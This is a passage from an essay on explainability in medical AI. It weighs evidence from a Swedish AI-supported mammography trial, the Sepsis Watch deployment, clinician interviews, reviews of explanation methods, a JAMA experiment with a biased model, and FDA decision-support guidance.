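An accurate prediction helps nobody if the doctor ignores it. Suppose radiologists overlook 100 tumours. A black box flags 90 of them, but the radiologists distrust it and act on only half of its warnings, so 45 are caught. A readable model flags only 70, but they act on four-fifths of its warnings, so 56 are caught. Insisting on the more accurate black box could then be a prejudice that leads to more deaths. Hatherley and colleagues argue that because of such cases, developers may have good reason to build the less accurate model, even if doctors' preference for it is mere prejudice. They also think the preference may be justified, because studies have found that people are more likely to reject an algorithm's good advice when they see the algorithm as opaque.

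This is a serious defence of the slogan Lipton attacked, since it treats the doctor's refusal as a reason in itself to use an interpretable model. Lipton's warning about concessions to institutional biases partly answers it, because a hospital might do better to train its doctors than to buy a worse model. Hatherley and colleagues also present their case as a possibility, and cite no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate but interpretable model.

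London's demand for prospective trials addresses this objection. Such a trial measures what doctors and the model achieve together, so if doctors ignored the model, their patients would do no better and the model would fail the trial. Grote credits London with insisting on patient outcomes as well as accuracy. The objection therefore applies to anyone who chooses a model by its accuracy score alone, which London's conditions forbid.

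### The Swedish mammography trial

In 2023, Hatherley and colleagues noted a lack of evidence that even very accurate medical AI benefited patients. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening has since provided some. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

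The AI was Transpara, a commercial deep-learning system. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which appeared in the radiologists' worklist and next to the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots and scored each one, but it gave no explanation of why a spot was suspicious. Radiologists first read the images without these marks and then switched them on. They had instructions to call back the women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

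*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported how many cancers the radiologists found and how many readings they needed. The final report added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

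| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, screening found 338 cancers and another 82 were diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers), so screening found 80.5% of the total. With AI, the radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms.

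The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers by more than 20% over ordinary screening, a limit the researchers had set in advance. They observed 12% fewer, with a statistical uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI support therefore stayed within the limit, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The women with AI support had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards, which suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years. Earlier treatment may still have helped these women, since most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, but the trial did not measure deaths.

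This is largely the kind of justification London asks for, since researchers tested a black box on a specific task against existing care in a prospective trial. The marks fit Chan's idea of a co-pilot, because a radiologist could examine the marked spot and judge it for herself. The risk score had a larger role, since it determined whether a second radiologist would see the images. A radiologist could read the mammogram again, but she could not find out why it had scored 6 instead of 10. The hospital's grounds for using the score this way came from testing, including earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10.

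The trial had no group whose radiologists received explanations, so it did not test whether explanations would have improved the results. It also tested only one version of the software in one setting. According to Lång and colleagues, the sixteen radiologists all worked at a single unit in Malmö, most had more than five years' experience, and every image came from the same manufacturer's equipment. Kristina Lång, who led the study, told Lund University that many Swedish regions had begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and that getting started in principle only required adding software to existing IT systems. Under London's conditions, each region should also check how the system performs on its own machines and patients, and keep checking after the system has replaced the second reader.

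## What doctors ask for and what explanations do

Lipton complained in 2017 that few researchers had asked doctors what they want. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want* (2019). The researchers knew of no earlier study that had asked the intended users of medical machine learning about explanations, which lends some support to Lipton's complaint.

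The interviewers asked each clinician to imagine a surprising warning. In intensive care, a program predicts that a patient's heart is about to stop, which the doctor had not suspected. In the emergency department, a program gives a high-risk score to a patient who looks well.

The clinicians mainly wanted explanations so that they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which facts about the patient had led to the prediction, especially if it differed from their own judgment. One senior emergency doctor said that if a model departed from the usual protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous". They thought similar past patients might help with a diagnosis, but that nobody has time to read about them in an emergency. They could accept a less accurate model if they knew where it fell short, and they would keep using a tool only if it proved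 right about their own patients.

These ten people already knew something about machine learning, and anyone would want a reason for a surprising alarm. Still, their answers are more specific than "the doctor just won't accept that". They asked for reasons they could check and repeat to others, which a model can fail to provide even when all its calculations are visible.

### Sepsis Watch

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a tool that a team at Duke University built to check emergency patients for early signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The team didn't try to explain the tool's predictions. Experts disagree about how to define sepsis and don't fully understand its causes, so it was unclear what a good explanation would contain.

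Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates each patient's risk. A nurse watches the scores on an iPad and phones the emergency doctor about anyone above 60%, and the doctor decides whether to treat. At that threshold, about one warning in five is correct. The team put a nurse between the model and the doctor because an earlier alert system had interrupted staff more than 100 times a day about some patients, and staff had dismissed 86% of its alerts.

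The team tried to earn trust in other ways. Clinicians helped choose the data and the threshold, and the team tested the model on Duke's own patients and presented its failures and successes at staff meetings. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance and discussed switching the system off if care did not improve. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet for staff, based on drug labels, lists the model's purpose, its accuracy in tests, where not to use it, and the fact that it does not explain its scores.

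Sendak and colleagues defend this approach by comparing the model to a laboratory test. Most doctors who order a blood test have little idea how the laboratory produces the result. They know how often the test misses a disease or gives a false alarm, and they count on regulation to keep laboratories reliable.

A test result is a closer comparison than lithium because, like a risk score, it gives information about one patient. But a doctor who reads a potassium level knows what it measures and can use it to work out a cause and a treatment. A sepsis score combines many measurements, and the doctor has to find out which of them matter. At Duke, the nurses took on much of this work. They began reading the patient's chart before phoning the doctor, which nobody had planned, because they expected questions.

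Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need to be explainable but a model's outputs do not, and that connecting the two takes considerable work. They give a favourable account of a tool they built, and they published it before the trial had shown whether patients benefited. Still, their account shows that a hospital can put an unexplained model into routine use, as long as people supply the reasons for clinical decisions.

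### What doctors use

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of US physicians reported at least one use for AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The 2026 figure is based on the 1,342 physicians who answered the question about use, out of 1,692 who responded to the survey in January and February 2026.

This does not refute the slogan, because most of these uses have little to do with unexplained diagnosis. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting documents such as discharge instructions and progress notes (30%). A doctor can check a summary against the original study, or a draft against what she knows of the patient, without knowing how the model wrote either. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, and the survey report has no information on whether their tools gave reasons.

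The survey also asked physicians how important 21 factors were for adopting AI. Validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body was important to 88% of them, and assurances of data privacy to 86%. The report gives figures for only two other factors, recommendations from leaders and use by colleagues, which were each important to just under half. Majorities rated all but two of the 21 factors as important, so these must be the two exceptions. If explanations were among the 21 factors, most physicians rated them as important too.

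Physicians can call every factor important when they rate each one separately, but they had to prioritize when ranking the survey's seven regulatory measures, none of which concerned explanations. Clear rules on liability were the most common first choice, picked by 31%. Some of doctors' resistance to AI may therefore come from fear of being blamed for its mistakes, which an interpretable model would not remove.

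### When clinicians want an explanation

Interviews are better than ratings for finding out when an explanation matters. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The clinicians saw little need for explanations in simple matters, such as assigning a bed, and more need in complex or unfamiliar cases. They thought junior staff could learn from explanations, while senior staff would look at them mainly when a prediction differed from what they expected.

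The researchers also showed the clinicians a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient will deteriorate. Two methods explained the same correct prediction. In one case, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the second method's factors matched it. The disagreement did not greatly worry the clinicians as long as the prediction was right, because they would examine the patient anyway. Six indicated they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

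One senior doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth", and half of the participants made similar comments. They were judging whether an explanation was plausible, but a plausible explanation can still misrepresent how the model reached its output.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most at first and less as clinicians get to know a tool. But none of the participants reported using an AI-based tool at work, so they were describing how they expected to behave. Every model prediction in the exercise was also correct, and clinicians might care more about conflicting explanations if some of the alarms were false.

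*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 16 staff, including four physicians, who care for people with HIV in South Carolina. Their trust in AI was conditional and grew over time, and they wanted explanations that would help them decide what to do for the patient. They also considered patients' social circumstances central to judging risk. The staff had seen only a mock-up with three invented risk levels, so this study too is better evidence of what clinicians ask for than of what would help them.

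### Whether explanations improve decisions

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI for medical images. They excluded another 90 papers after reading the full text because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Their search terms included "physicians" and "questionnaires", so they would have missed many papers that never mentioned doctors. Lipton's complaint still applied to a good deal of research nine years later.

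The review counts how often explanations made things better or worse on each measure:

| What the studies measured | Assessments | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

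The 23 improvements in decisions are weaker evidence for explanations than they seem, because some studies compared doctors who had both AI and explanations with doctors who had neither. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. The review lists this as a positive result, but 5.2 points of the 6-point gain came from the prediction, and the 0.8 points from the explanation were not statistically significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

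Most of the evidence is also weak. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight tested AI in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible Covid-19 patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the explanations grew more detailed. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better.

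Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that make doctors compare alternatives. Showing 16 readers similar cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, and a study with ten clinicians had good results from presenting the evidence for and against a diagnosis. These methods deserve larger trials, but the evidence for them is thin. The largest study in their favour had 118 participants who were not medical experts.

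Doctors' trust is therefore a poor measure of success compared with the quality of their decisions. Another of the eight stronger studies found that ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output. A developer who asked only whether doctors found the explanation clear would have missed this.

### When the model is wrong

Greater trust is harmful if doctors extend it to bad advice. A persuasive explanation could worsen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when that advice is wrong.

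Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 patients and is right about 90. An explanation leads doctors to accept another 10% of the correct advice, which adds nine correct diagnoses, and another 50% of the wrong advice, which adds five errors. Doctors get four more patients right overall but become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. If the same AI is right about only 60 of 100 patients at another hospital, the same percentages add six correct diagnoses and 20 errors.

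Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 experiment in *JAMA* tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231). Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that participants saw six AI predictions.

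Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

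The problem was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The doctors on the pneumonia project had recognized that the asthma rule reflected how hospitals treated patients with asthma, but they were examining a general rule, written in words, before anyone used the model. A clinician who sees a highlighted image for one patient has a harder job, because she has to infer from it that the model is unreliable and then disregard its advice.

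The experiment used written cases and one style of explanation, so a better-designed explanation might help more, but later work gives little reason to expect that heatmaps would. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numerical details reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong advice. The review excluded this experiment from its main count because researchers had designed the explanations by hand.

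In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners each diagnose 40 patients with lung disease, using advice from an AI that explained itself with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected how much the doctors trusted the AI and how long they took, but had no significant effect on their accuracy. The AI's reliability did affect accuracy significantly. Doctors were right 97.5% of the time when the AI made fewer mistakes and 95.5% when it made more. The cases were so easy that no format had much room to improve on the others, and every doctor received explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help. It does suggest that doctors can trust one format more than another without diagnosing any better.

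Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two further studies of this kind. In a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In a 2026 randomized trial, Everett and colleagues found that AI opinions improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. That is a good reason to give doctors access to AI, but the comparison does not show how much the explanations contributed.

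### What a doctor must be able to check

In the United States, the law attaches consequences to a version of the doctor's demand. A statute of 2016 exempts some decision software from the rules for medical devices, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption. The guidance itself is not binding, but the four criteria it discusses come from the statute, and FDA (2026) requires software to meet all of them:

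- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heartbeat.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The last criterion is much more specific than a call for interpretable models because it identifies who needs to understand the advice and for what purpose. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. This information is similar to what appears on Duke's "Model Facts" sheet. It would help a doctor judge whether a tool suits her patient,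 but it would not explain why the tool gave him a high score.

*5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports the FDA's view that a professional may be unable to review the basis of advice intended for time-critical decisions. The agency does not define "time-critical", but it gives an example. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from data such as blood pressure and smoking, if the program meets the other criteria. The rules apply if the program predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The Toronto clinicians had similarly said that they had no time to study past cases in an emergency.

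The FDA regulates software that fails a criterion as a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A black box can therefore still reach American hospitals as a regulated device, and a system that reads mammograms remains a device however well its advice is explained. Broadly, either the doctor can check the advice or the regulator oversees the product. The weak point is the assumption that doctors who can check advice will not depend on it too much. In the *JAMA* experiment, clinicians could see that the biased model was using irrelevant features, but its advice still misled them.

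Lipton has since joined the leadership of Abridge, a company whose software drafts doctors' notes from recordings of patient visits. Abridge says a doctor can select a passage in a draft and go to the part of the conversation that supports it. This lets the doctor check the note against what the patient said, though it does not explain how the model wrote the passage. The company has a commercial interest in presenting its notes as easy to verify, and busy doctors may not follow the links.
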